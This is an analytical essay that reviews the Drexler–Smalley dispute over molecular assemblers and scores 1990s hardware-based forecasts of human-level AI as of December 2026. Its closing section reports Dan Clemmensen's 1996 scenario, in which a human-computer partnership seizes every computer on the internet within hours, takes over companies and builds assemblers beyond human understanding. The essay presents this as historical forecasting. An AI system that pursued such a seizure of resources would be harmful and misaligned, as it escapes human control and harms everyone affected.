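In his reply to the open letter, Smalley granted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, then made a better argument. He wrote that enzymes work only in water, which rules out making silicon, steel, copper and nearly every other material that modern technology depends on. So either the assembler can make little beyond the materials found in living things, or it needs a kind of chemistry that nobody has discovered.

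Drexler answered that his factories would use no enzymes or solvent. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring reactive molecules together, a process he called "machine-phase" chemistry. Because the molecules could not move freely, most unwanted reactions would never start. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, a designer could change the angle, the ingredients or the neighbouring atoms, or choose something else to make. He expected each device to perform about a million steps a second, as reliably as a computer switches its circuits.

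Smalley was not persuaded. He agreed that a robot arm could push two molecules into reacting, but thought it would usually be the wrong reaction. He said the reactions that worked reliably would make "a very, very short list".

Smalley was wrong that enzymes work only in water. The Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?*, which argues Drexler's side, cites a 1984 paper showing that many enzymes also work in organic solvents without water, and points to other enzymes that act on vapours. This refutes the argument as Smalley put it, but an enzyme that works in a solvent still can't make a silicon crystal.

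The two men disagreed mainly about the length of the list, and they couldn't settle that by writing letters. Drexler relied on the calculations in *Nanosystems*, which he said had withstood a decade of scientific scrutiny, but it is hard to know how much scrutiny they received. Edward Wolf, who had led Cornell University's nanofabrication laboratory for its first ten years, told Platt that he hadn't considered Drexler's work important enough to read. If other critics hadn't read it either, the absence of a published refutation is weak evidence that the calculations were right.

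Recent experiments at CBN Nano Technologies partly settle the dispute between Smalley and Drexler. Smalley was wrong about bonding carbon to prepared silicon, which usually worked. On bare silicon, the tool often tore out an atom instead, as Smalley had warned, and the team then redesigned the tool, as Drexler had recommended. CBN lists only three working reactions so far, but very few people have tried to add more.

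### A possible machine is not a plan

Some of the movement's own members doubted that assemblers would arrive soon. In *Theoretical Applied Science* (Szabo 1994), Nick Szabo, who wrote as an Extropian, answered the common complaint that nanotechnology's proponents only talked. He argued that their job was to work out what well-tested physics allows people to build, much as theoretical computer scientists work out what any computer can do, and to leave the building to others. They aimed to show that assemblers can exist, not to predict that they will. Szabo dismissed hopes of getting them soon as "false optimism", and thought engineers and investors were right to scoff at anyone who proposed building them at the time.

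Szabo also borrowed a phrase from Tim May, another member of the circle, who worried about the "product desert" between present technology and nanotechnology, where a company would have to pay for years of work with nothing to sell. Szabo suggested studying this gap by writing imaginary business plans, with cost projections and cash-flow spreadsheets, and had drafted one for a gold mine on Mars.

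Drexler argued, as Reason describes it, that several routes led to assemblers, including protein design, microscope probes and molecules that assemble themselves. Every step would bring its own rewards, so the people taking it would not need to believe in assemblers or even care about them. Once they came close, assemblers would be too tempting not to pursue. At a Senate hearing in June 1992, Al Gore asked when to expect results, and Drexler said that "15 years would not be surprising" for major, large-scale applications, which put them in 2007.

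Much of this came true. Researchers advanced along all the routes, and the steps brought rewards. But researchers chose their next steps for the rewards, and those steps did not necessarily lead towards an assembler. Someone who can place single phosphorus atoms in silicon has good reason to build parts for a quantum computer, and very little reason to work on a molecular conveyor belt. Drexler's argument depended on each useful step also making the next step towards an assembler attractive, and he gave no good reason to expect that.

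Platt found the same gap in the laboratories of 1993. Merkle and Drexler were designing a robot arm of about four million atoms, but it existed only on a computer screen, and none of the researchers in the survey was building any part of it. The smallest real control devices were still 1,000 times too big to handle single atoms in three dimensions. Cornell's laboratory, with 250 graduate students and $4 million a year, was carving ever smaller devices out of silicon. "We have no idea how to do 3-D assembly," Wolf said. At the University of Utah, the biologist David Blair studied the rotary motor that drives bacteria, about a quarter of the size of the planned arm, by damaging its proteins and watching how it failed. Mark Voelker, a graduate student in Arizona, had built a microscope with two tips and thought he could build a complete nanotechnology workbench for about $100,000. Merkle said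 that moving molecules with the microscopes of the day was like making a wristwatch "with a sharpened stick".

Simson Garfinkel had noticed why the first assembler would be so hard to build. He asked how an assembler would find the molecules it needed, since it could not see them. Drexler replied that they would arrive in known positions on something like a conveyor belt. Garfinkel then asked what would put them on the belt. Drexler proposed special-purpose machinery, somewhat like enzymes, that would catch molecules from a surrounding solution and pass them on. The design is reasonable, but it means that somebody has to make the first assembler's sorting machines, conveyors, tools and control system without an assembler. Zyvex Labs came to a similar view, explaining on its website that a real assembler must be a complete system, and that making billions of components work in parallel would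 take at least as much development as the arm.

The 1990 debate also shows why chemists found Drexler so hard to argue with. Rick Danheiser, an MIT chemistry professor, had told Garfinkel that some ring-shaped structures in Drexler's mechanical computer could not exist. After telephoning Danheiser, Drexler reported that Danheiser agreed the rings could be stable inside a machine that kept them from reacting with one another. Garfinkel thought this sort of dispute was hopeless, because if one structure proved unstable, Drexler could draw another.

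Drexler didn't really disagree. He wrote that nobody would try to build his designs then, because the tools didn't exist, and that nobody was likely to build them later, because better designs would exist by then. Garfinkel wanted that sentence as a footnote to every molecular structure Drexler published. The statement was honest, but it also means the designs weren't evidence of when molecular manufacturing would arrive. A drawing of a machine that nobody will ever build can show that such machines are possible, but not how many years it would take to build a working one.

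By the end of the decade little had changed. In MIT Technology Review's *Will the Real Nanotech Please Stand Up?* (1999), Mark Reed of Yale University said that nobody had verified any of Drexler's ideas by experiment, and the magazine found that the advocates had elegant models but no clear plan for building them. By one estimate, making a single computer chip atom by atom with the microscopes then available would take 1,000 years. The advocates conceded that their vision would take decades, although Drexler, if Yudkowsky remembered correctly, was giving a date only fourteen years away that same year.

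### How the money went to nanoscale materials

Drexler helped to put nanotechnology on the US government's agenda. *Will Small be Beautiful?* (McCray, 2005) traces the idea from the 1992 hearing, where Gore was enthusiastic, to a federal programme worth almost a billion dollars a year. Mihail Roco, a mechanical engineer at the National Science Foundation, organised the programme and wanted to rid the subject of its exaggerated claims. The timing helped, because the Cold War was over, Congress worried about economic competition, and Japan had pledged $225 million for nanotechnology in 1991. In March 1999 Roco presented the White House with a plan for about $500 million in a single year.

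President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. McCray puts its first-year funding from Congress at $465 million. Neal Lane, Clinton's science adviser and one of the initiative's main advocates, gives the figure as $422 million in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*. In 1998 Lane had told Congress about manufactured objects that could repair themselves, an idea that McCray traces to Drexler. The promoters thus used some of Drexler's promises without adopting his programme.

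The new initiative defined nanotechnology mainly as work on structures between 1 and 100 nanometres across, and it emphasised the new properties materials have at that scale. That definition suits particles, coatings and electronic components. The "grand challenges" that Lane lists include stronger materials, electronics and medical diagnosis, but not an assembler. About two-thirds of the money went to university researchers. Smalley, who spoke for the plan at a House hearing in June 1999, praised nanotechnology for being "intrinsically small science" that many separate groups could do. Drexler instead wanted a coordinated engineering project in which people would design the parts to work together. According to McCray, the main commercial results by 2005 were stain-resistant trousers and better cosmetics.

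The Foresight Institute said the initiative had given no money directly to molecular manufacturing. The institute was not neutral, but The New Atlantis also concluded that virtually all the money had gone to more ordinary research. Congress had wanted at least some of it spent on molecular manufacturing.

In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* that self-copying assemblers might run out of control and destroy the living world. Foresight thought Smalley then declared assemblers impossible in order to protect the initiative's funding, some of which paid for his own research. Smalley did worry that such warnings would frighten the public, and in 2003 he accused Drexler's circle of having "scared our children". But he had made both of his finger objections in 1997, before Joy's article and the initiative, so this motive can't explain where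 they came from, though it may explain how certain he sounded in 2001. McCray found no direct evidence that Joy's warning affected the debate in Congress.

So the complaint about money is accurate, but more money may not have been enough. Zyvex had a rich founder and a $25 million federal award, and its assembler was still ten years away when half the award was spent. Other countries' nanotechnology programmes did not produce an assembler either. The complaint is also hard to reconcile with the original forecasts. In 1990 Drexler called nanotechnology "effectively inevitable" in a competitive world, and in 1992 he argued that useful by-products would draw researchers towards the goal whether or not they believed in it. By 2003 he was writing that uncoordinated science projects could not achieve it. If the later view is right, the 1992 argument was wrong, and so was any date that depended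 on it.

CBN, a private company, provides the best evidence that a lack of dedicated research held molecular manufacturing back. It paid people to work specifically on mechanosynthesis, and they produced results that decades of general research on small structures had not. A dedicated programme in 2000 might have produced those results years earlier, but it would then have faced the problems of speed, automation and scale that CBN has not solved.

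### The 2006 review

Drexler repeatedly asked for an independent scientific review, and got something close to one. The House version of the bill that became the nanotechnology act of 2003 called for a "study on molecular manufacturing", according to *Molecular manufacturing* (2010), a blog post sympathetic to Drexler. The final text, which the National Academies reprint, instead asked for a study of "molecular self-assembly", a much less controversial subject. The committee that carried out the study held a workshop in February 2005 and decided to consider the broader question of molecular manufacturing anyway.

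It described self-assembly as useful but limited. Molecules that fall into place by themselves already give manufacturers useful materials and simple devices, but plain self-assembly can't correct mistakes, so products with more parts are more likely to have faults. Complex products therefore need some further means of control, such as the proposed assembler.

The National Research Council committee sided with neither Smalley nor Drexler on assemblers. It said their feasibility was difficult to evaluate because nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas in a laboratory. Drexler's supporters could model the tools on a computer but could not make them, and knowing that a structure would be stable is not enough to build it. The committee concluded that the arguments "do not yet constitute a research strategy or a research plan". It also thought nobody could reliably predict which reactions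 such machines could carry out, how fast they would work, how often they would fail, how efficiently they would use energy, or what the best way to develop them would be. It advised the government to fund researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations and connect them to the theory.

The committee compared Drexler's work with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on reaching space by rocket and with studies of "space elevators", cables that would carry loads into orbit. Tsiolkovsky was right, and the first satellite flew 54 years later, but nobody has built a space elevator. The comparison leaves open which of the two an assembler resembles, and in 2006 nobody could have said much more.

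The review gives only one date of its own, for the more modest technology of patterning materials at the scale of atoms. Industry would reach that point in about 40 years, around 2046, if chipmakers kept halving the size of their smallest features about every five years. The committee added that what actually happened would depend on many things nobody could predict.

Both sides could find something to like in the National Academies review. Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* called it "quite good compared to previous reports out of DC". A year later, researchers from several US national laboratories took part in Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Roadmap* (2007), so the subject was no longer confined to enthusiasts. But the review supports the missing-path explanation better than either of the other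 two, because its committee took the idea seriously and still could not find a plan to fund, twenty years after *Engines of Creation*.

### Drexler's own explanation

In *Radical Abundance* (2013), Drexler put much of the blame on the National Nanotechnology Initiative. He argued that its promoters had won support by promising to build things with atomic precision, then defined the field by size and dropped that goal. Another cause, in his view, was that scientists study what exists, one result at a time, and have little reason to design a whole manufacturing system, which is an engineer's task. Meanwhile, chemists and molecular biologists had become much better at making atomically precise structures, but they did not call this work nanotechnology. Drexler now preferred the name "atomically precise manufacturing".

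McCray's history supports the first part of this. The remark about chemists and biologists is harder to reconcile with a lack of funding, because their fields had plenty of money and made the progress Drexler describes, but still didn't produce an assembler. It does fit Garfinkel's 1990 forecast that future manufacturers would arrange atoms by methods that looked "a lot more like conventional chemistry and biology" than like Drexler's tiny machines. Work on folded DNA and designed proteins has so far proved Garfinkel right.

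### Objections that nobody has tested

Some of the critics' other doubts remain unresolved because no experiment has come close to testing them. In 1990 Robert Silby, a chemist at MIT, objected that molecules vibrate and bend, so they would not behave like the rigid gears in Drexler's drawings. Drexler said he had calculated the effects of heat on his designs and allowed for them. CBN avoided the problem by working at temperatures far below those of any factory, which greatly reduces the vibration caused by heat.

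No experiment has answered Garfinkel's question about the conveyor belt either. CBN's operators use each carbon-carrying tool only once, so they have not yet needed a way to reload it. Smalley's doubt that an assembler could ever make another assembler is even further from being tested, because nobody has built an assembler.

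## Did forecasts based on computer power get the date of AI right?

The two best-known forecasts haven't reached their deadlines yet, since Vernor Vinge's range ends in 2030 and Ray Kurzweil's date is 2029. AI in December 2026 is close enough to what they described that either could still prove right. Several less famous forecasts have already proved wrong. The hardware forecasts used to set these dates can also be checked now, and they range from almost exactly right to wrong by a factor of thousands.

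People forecasting the date of AI had an advantage over people forecasting the date of assemblers, who could not graph progress towards one. Hans Moravec could plot how much computing $1,000 had bought since 1900. Hardware extrapolation extends that graph to the computing power of a human brain and takes the year it reaches that level as roughly the year of human-level AI.

### From the retina to a year

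Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives enough figures to follow the whole calculation:

1. Choose a part of the nervous system whose job programmers can already do. Moravec built robots that could see, so he chose the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, some ten times a second.
2. Count the instructions a computer needs for the same job. Robot vision programs took about 100 per detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
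3. Scale up to the whole brain. Moravec put it at 100,000 times the size of the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS.
4. Choose a price. Moravec thought nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person, so he waited for a brain's worth of computing to cost about $1,000.
5. Extend the trend. Computers had doubled in power every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. AI programs had about 500 MIPS to work with in 1998, between 17 and 18 doublings short of the target. That gives 2016, 2024 or 2033, depending on which doubling time continues. Moravec said the 2020s.
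6. Assume that the software will be ready at about the same time.

The brain estimate in step 3 is less reliable than it looks. Moravec describes a retina less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, but an adult human retina covers about ten square centimetres, so the brain is only several thousand times as large as the retina. He also checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the equivalent of about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but he had no separate measurement of that fraction, so almost any other result would have fitted as well.

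In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, which the journal published alongside the article, Hanson (1998) complained that Moravec hadn't answered the obvious objections. In the same exchange, Anders Sandberg redid the brain estimate in two ways. Comparing the brain with the retina by number of neurons instead of volume makes the brain 1,000 to 10,000 times larger, which lowers the total to between 10¹² and 10¹³, although Sandberg mistakenly wrote that it would raise it. Counting signals between the small columns of cells in the cortex gave 10¹⁶.

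Other forecasters estimated the brain's computing power by counting the connections between neurons. In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) used 5,000 connections per neuron, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, and rounded the result to 10¹⁷. He treated that as an upper limit and Moravec's 10¹⁴ as a lower one.

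A thousandfold disagreement over the brain estimate doesn't ruin the method, because computer power grows exponentially. A tenfold error takes only 3.3 doublings to make up, which moves the date by three to seven years. A mistake in step 6 is much more serious, because a missing idea might delay AI by fifty years or not at all.

### The predicted machines and the real ones

Whether the hardware forecasts were right depends partly on which operations are counted. Sandberg warned in 1998 that MIPS figures depend heavily on the type of machine and the test program. On ordinary programs, a $1,000 desktop computer of 2025 runs at roughly 100,000 MIPS, about a thousandth of Moravec's estimate for the human brain. But AI programs run mostly on graphics chips, which do thousands of simple calculations at once. Such a desktop might contain Nvidia's RTX 5060, which does about 2 × 10¹³ calculations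 a second with 32-bit numbers and about four times as many with the less precise 16-bit numbers that neural networks can use. The table gives speeds for graphics chips, using 32-bit numbers unless otherwise noted.

| Forecast | Operations per second | Machine and date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $10 million supercomputer before 2010 | Met by 2004, for about $6 million |
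| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $1,000 computer by 2030 | Met in about 2020 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 computer before 2030 | 2 × 10¹³ in 2025, or 8 × 10¹³ at 16 bits |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Best supercomputer, 2004–2008 | Met in 2005 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹⁷ | Best supercomputer, 2015–2024 | Met in 2018 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10¹² | $1,000 computer in 2009 | Met |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $1,000 computer in 2019 | About 3,000 times too high |
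| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁹ | $1,000 computer in 2029 | About a million times above the 2025 level |

Moravec's 1988 figures come from *Mind Children*, his book on the future of robots. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled the desktop price as $10,000, but it is $1,000 in a passage from *Mind Children* that Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, quotes in the comments on a 2021 essay by Yudkowsky. The forecast holds at either price. The $6 million cluster was 1,100 Macintosh computers that Virginia Tech had wired together.

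Moravec's 1998 forecast is on course. A thousand dollars in 1998 was worth about two thousand in 2025, and a computer at that price can do more than 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. It falls slightly short of that speed on 32-bit numbers and far short when running ordinary programs. But Moravec wanted to know when AI programs would have enough power, and those run on graphics chips, so the speed of the graphics chip seems the fair test.

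Bostrom's forecast held up best. He started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which did 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second, and assumed that speeds would double every 12 or 18 months. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed his lower figure in 2005, and the US government's Summit passed his upper one in 2018. El Capitan, the fastest machine at the end of 2025, does about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Bostrom also cautioned that the trend had little predictive power beyond about 2012.

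Kurzweil greatly overestimated how fast computers would improve. In the chapter summaries of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that a $1,000 computer would perform a trillion calculations a second in 2009 and match a human brain in 2019. On his own estimate of the brain's computing power, that is a 20,000-fold improvement in ten years, or a doubling every eight or nine months. The real improvement was less than tenfold. He soon lowered his forecasts. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) reports that by 2001 he had moved the date for a $1,000 computer to match a human brain to 2023. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* finds that in his 2005 book he expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations a second in the early 2030s, 200 times less than he had earlier forecast for 2029.

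The main surprise was that individual processors nearly stopped getting faster in the mid-2000s because they ran too hot. Vinge had named a similar levelling-off as a bad sign for his forecast, though he expected a different cause. Chipmakers kept increasing computing power by putting more processors side by side, which does little for word-processing software but suits neural networks. Bostrom had pointed out that brain-like programs would need only a great many moderately fast processors.

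### Waiting for the software

Forecasts of computer power can't date AI without some link between hardware and software, and the forecasters relied on judgement for that link. Moravec's own estimates varied widely. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) recalls arguing in 1978 that a crash programme linking millions of microprocessors might produce humanlike performance in as little as ten years. Later versions of that article said twenty years, and in both 1988 and 1998 he said forty. The first two estimates depended on spending that never happened, so they aren't failed forecasts. The last two put humanlike machines in 2028 and 2038, so the predicted date moved back ten years in a decade.

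His estimate of the brain's computing power rose from 10¹² operations a second in the 1970s to 10¹³ in 1988 and 10¹⁴ in 1998. Faster growth in computing made up for some of this, so his date for the hardware stayed in the 2020s while his date for the machines moved later.

Moravec's dates varied even within 1998. In April he told a commenter that he was "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020". In May he wrote of humanlike competence in forty years, at the end of four decade-long generations of robots with the minds of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a person. His article allowed another half-century for machines to match people at everything. All these dates rest on the same projected growth in computer power. Dan Clemmensen guessed in the commentary that reprogrammable chips had already made the hardware affordable, which would leave only "a small matter of programming".

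Bostrom separated the hardware and software questions more clearly. He made what he called a wild guess that within about fifteen years, by 2012, neuroscientists would know enough about how the brain learns for programmers to copy its basic principles. He combined this guess with the hardware dates to make his case for superhuman AI in the first third of the century. In a March 2008 postscript, he explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, and that he gave superintelligence by 2033 a probability of less than 50%.

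Kurzweil expected the software to come from the brain as well. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he compared the effort to reverse-engineer the brain with the project to sequence the human genome.

Vinge was more cautious. He expected many false starts in developing the software, so he thought self-aware machines would come only after people had built hardware "substantially more powerful" than the brain. He also thought closer links between people and computers were probably a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI alone.

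In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet, trained on two graphics cards made for video games, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. It learned by backpropagation, a method from the 1980s that adjusts each connection according to how much it contributed to the error. Bostrom had written that backpropagation worked for networks of a few thousand neurons but scaled badly, and he had looked to biology for a replacement. His guess of 2012 for the software was remarkably good, but the software used a method he had more or less ruled out. The large language models that followed also use backpropagation, and their developers did not have to work out how the brain learns.

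### Passing their own tests in December 2026

AI has now done things that would have convinced many people in the 1990s that it had arrived. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that the company's AI, Claude, found the proof and that Alpöge guided the approach. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. On 21 November, after several independent checks, the communities around Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

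Three days before the proof appeared, the research group Epoch AI (November 2026) published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Epoch gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Epoch found that in the research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and struggle to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. One organisation's tasks are a small sample, and two Claude models did analyse a data centre as well as a contractor. But this was ordinary professional research, which a machine that can do everything people do should be able to manage.

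In *The Technological Singularity*, notes for a 2010 talk, Vinge (2010) set the hardest test by defining the singularity as the arrival of creatures "who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension". He repeated that he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030, and said that hardware was still on Moravec's track. The Riemann proof settled a problem that had been open since 1859, but Epoch's results show that AI does not surpass humans in every dimension. Vinge also described a route to the singularity through close links between people and computers, but a mathematician giving instructions to a program, as Alpöge did with Claude, falls short of that.

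As he expected, the event did not happen before 2005, and his forecast has four years left to come true. He also wrote, more loosely, that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive "during the next thirty years", a period that ended at the end of March 2023. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier, was impressive, but nobody could sensibly claim that it surpassed people in every respect, so that version of the forecast missed by at least three years.

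Kurzweil's result depends on which of his tests one uses. Asked in 2013 how long it would take to build a functioning artificial brain, he answered, in an interview with O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, that he had "consistently said 2029". The publisher of Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer*, describes the same forecast as human-level intelligence. AI Impacts reports it as a machine able to pass a Turing test, in which a judge holds typed conversations with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. These are three different achievements:

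- A short Turing test is already behind us. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, reported that judges in five-minute conversations picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a humanlike character. Kurzweil's 2002 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor has much stricter rules, under which three judges question each candidate for two hours.
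- Human-level intelligence is close in some kinds of work, but Epoch's results show that AI hasn't reached it in general.
- An artificial brain built by copying the real one is nowhere near. If that is the test, 2029 will almost certainly fail.

Kurzweil's 1999 book also predicted that by 2029 machines would claim to be conscious and most people would accept the claim. Programs can make the claim, but most people don't accept it yet.

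Bostrom's test for superintelligence covers practically every field, including wisdom and social skills. The Riemann proof is good evidence that Claude passes in mathematics, but it can't reliably pick out the main finding in a set of results, so it doesn't yet have the wisdom the test requires.

Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape and computing power to a rising flood. He put arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. This picture has held up well. The Riemann proof shows how far AI has come in theorem-proving, while robots still handle unfamiliar objects and places much less well than people do. His schedule for robots has not held up, because it put humanlike reasoning in the fourth generation, around 2040, after robots had mastered the physical skills of lizards, mice and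 monkeys, and reasoning arrived before those skills.

| Forecaster | Date for AI | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, April 1998 | Around 2020 | Missed by about 6 years so far |
| Vinge, 1993 | Within thirty years, by 2023 | Missed by at least 3 years |
| Moravec, 1988 | About 2028 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 1999 onwards | 2029 | Open; likely on a Turing test, unlikely for an artificial brain |
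| Vinge, 1993 and 2010 | 2005 to 2030 | Open; right about 2005 |
| Bostrom, 1998 and 2008 | By 2033, with a probability under 50% | Open |
| Moravec, May 1998 | About 2038 | Open |

### Why the brain might be the wrong yardstick

Yudkowsky's 2021 essay is the best-known attack on the method. He had used similar reasoning as a teenager, and he says in the essay that it didn't work for him either. He argues that the date of AI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing it takes to build one at each level of knowledge. Forecasters have a graph of the first but almost no information about the other two, and careful work on chip prices can't make up for that.

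Yudkowsky's clearest argument compares computing power to electrical power. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy in completely different ways. Yudkowsky says the same is true of computation, and that comparing the computing power of brains and chips seems reasonable only because people know so little about how a brain uses it or how a future AI would.

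He also gives reasons to think a skilled designer could need less computing power than a brain uses. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, so a brain has to do many things in parallel that a chip could do faster in sequence. By his figures, the brain also uses about half a million times more energy than physics requires for its calculations, so evolution hasn't come close to a perfect design. An unskilled designer might need far more computing power than a brain. The brain's computing power is therefore one point on an unknown curve, and there is no reason to assume it lies in the middle of the range.

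The essay is a dialogue in which an imaginary Moravec predicts AI in 2010, a prediction the real Moravec apparently didn't make. Christiano could trace that date only to the forecast about supercomputers. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, skimmed *Mind Children* and found Moravec saying that machines would surpass people in every important way within fifty years. This weakens the essay as history, but it doesn't affect the argument about the missing graphs.

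Hanson had found the same gap in 1998. He asked why progress should follow computing power in areas where researchers thought the bottleneck was knowledge. Moravec answered that computing was "the pacing factor for AI" and offered a small model in which a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would have enough power for full AI in year 20. Dismissing all but ten and spending the savings on supercomputers would provide that power in year 14, but he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. Hanson replied that the model didn't include how much trial and error was needed. He added that if extra researchers could always speed things up, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people when the hardware became cheap.

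### The case for computing power

The reply to Yudkowsky is that computing power did set the pace of AI progress. In the most popular comment on the essay, Carl Shulman pointed out that the computing power available to AI researchers had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers had grown by only a few. He argued that plausible ways of dividing the credit for progress give more of it to hardware.

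Christiano described a test of how much hardware and software each contributed to progress in computer chess. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about 50 times less computing than the winner did. With modern hardware, it could have won while spending more than 1,000 times less on computing. By that measure, hardware contributed much more. But he noted that software contributed more to reaching the standard of 2015, because the old programs can't reach it with any realistic amount of computing.

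Vanessa Kosoy raised the same difficulty, asking whether any amount of computing would let Eliza, a 1960s chatbot that turned its users' sentences back into questions, compete with GPT-3. Mark Xu suggested that every method improves with more computing up to some limit, and that new methods help mainly by raising that limit. This answer fits both sides' evidence. In his account, researchers tend to find a suitable method soon after the hardware for it exists, much as Moravec had assumed.

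A rough calculation supports the view that the brain estimates were at least in the right region. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain running at Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second performs 10²³ operations by the age of thirty. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10²³. At Kurzweil's rate, the thirty-year total is 2 × 10²⁵, close to outside estimates for GPT-4, which finished training in 2022. The first language models that many people found useful took an amount of computation between those two totals to train. This comparison is made in hindsight, and someone else could have chosen a different length of time, but a measure unrelated to AI could easily have been wrong by a factor of a billion.

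However, Moravec badly underestimated how much people would spend on computers for AI. He thought AI would wait for $1,000 machines because nobody would see enough value in a more expensive one. When a commenter suggested spending $20 million, he replied that hundreds of millions would be needed and nobody would pay. Companies now spend billions. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI built a training computer from 100,000 Nvidia chips, each doing about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, for a total of 10²⁰, a million times Moravec's estimate for the human brain. He correctly expected big computers "at the factory" to learn from large collections of examples and pass the results to cheaper machines, but he imagined the factory computers as perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones in the robots.

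### If 2029 turns out to be right

Even if a machine passes Kurzweil's test in 2029, his calculation will have been wrong. It assumed that $1,000 would by then buy as much computing power as a thousand human brains, but it will probably buy less than a hundredth of one brain's. The date would be right because two large errors cancelled out. He greatly underestimated how much investors would spend on computers and greatly overestimated how fast computers would improve.

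Moravec's method would hold up better. He was roughly right about the trend in computer prices, and about hardware holding AI back until it became cheap enough to experiment with. He wrote that many experienced AI researchers of the time found a wait of a few centuries more believable. The capabilities of AI in 2026 are strong evidence against their view.

How strongly a correct forecast would support hardware extrapolation depends on how easily the same date could have been reached another way. Suppose that the method, if sound, gave a 60% chance of human-level AI between 2020 and 2035, and that someone with no method spread the date evenly over the century, giving that period 15%. AI in 2029 would then be four times as likely if the method was sound, so a person who began with even odds should end up 80% confident in the method. The percentages are invented, but they show why one success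 would support the method without proving it. Successes for Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil would together count as little more than one, because Vinge relied on Moravec's estimate and all three extended the same trend.

The method can also give different dates. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, which provoked Yudkowsky's essay, also starts from the brain but tries to estimate the computing power needed to train an AI as well as to run one. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. If AI arrives by 2030, the cruder calculations of the 1990s will have been closer than this much more careful one, which had twenty more years of data.

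## Why did some Extropians expect a singularity before 2010?

Very few Extropians expected a singularity before 2010. The best documented examples are Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Both thought computers were already powerful enough for a singularity, or nearly so, and that somebody might write the necessary software at any time. Yudkowsky also expected nanotechnology by about 2010 and feared it would wipe out humanity unless AI came first. By Vinge's test, no singularity had happened by December 2026.

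### Clemmensen's ten years

In 1997 Clemmensen reminded the Extropians list that in May 1996 he had predicted a singularity within a decade. A month before making the prediction, Clemmensen (1996), in *Paths to the Singularity*, had described how he thought it would happen. The trigger would be something slightly more intelligent than the cleverest person, where "intelligence" meant technical creativity. He thought it would probably be a partnership between people and computers, and he expected these steps:

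1. The people supply goals, decisions and pattern recognition, and the computer supplies storage, retrieval and calculation. The computer shows its data as fast-moving pictures, like those of the video game Doom, and the people answer with a joystick and a microphone.
2. The partnership rewrites its own software and takes over all the computers on the internet, within a few hours at most.
3. It gains control of suitable companies and orders new machine tools and more computers. A human-level intelligence would need between a few days and three weeks for this, but the partnership might need only hours.
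4. It builds assemblers, and from then on people cannot understand what it is doing.

Clemmensen thought the hardware of 1996 was probably good enough. He also thought this route needed no breakthrough in understanding the mind, whereas AI research still had major gaps to fill. These views explain why he expected the event soon, but not why he chose ten years. He gave no date in the paper and did not estimate how long the software would take to write.

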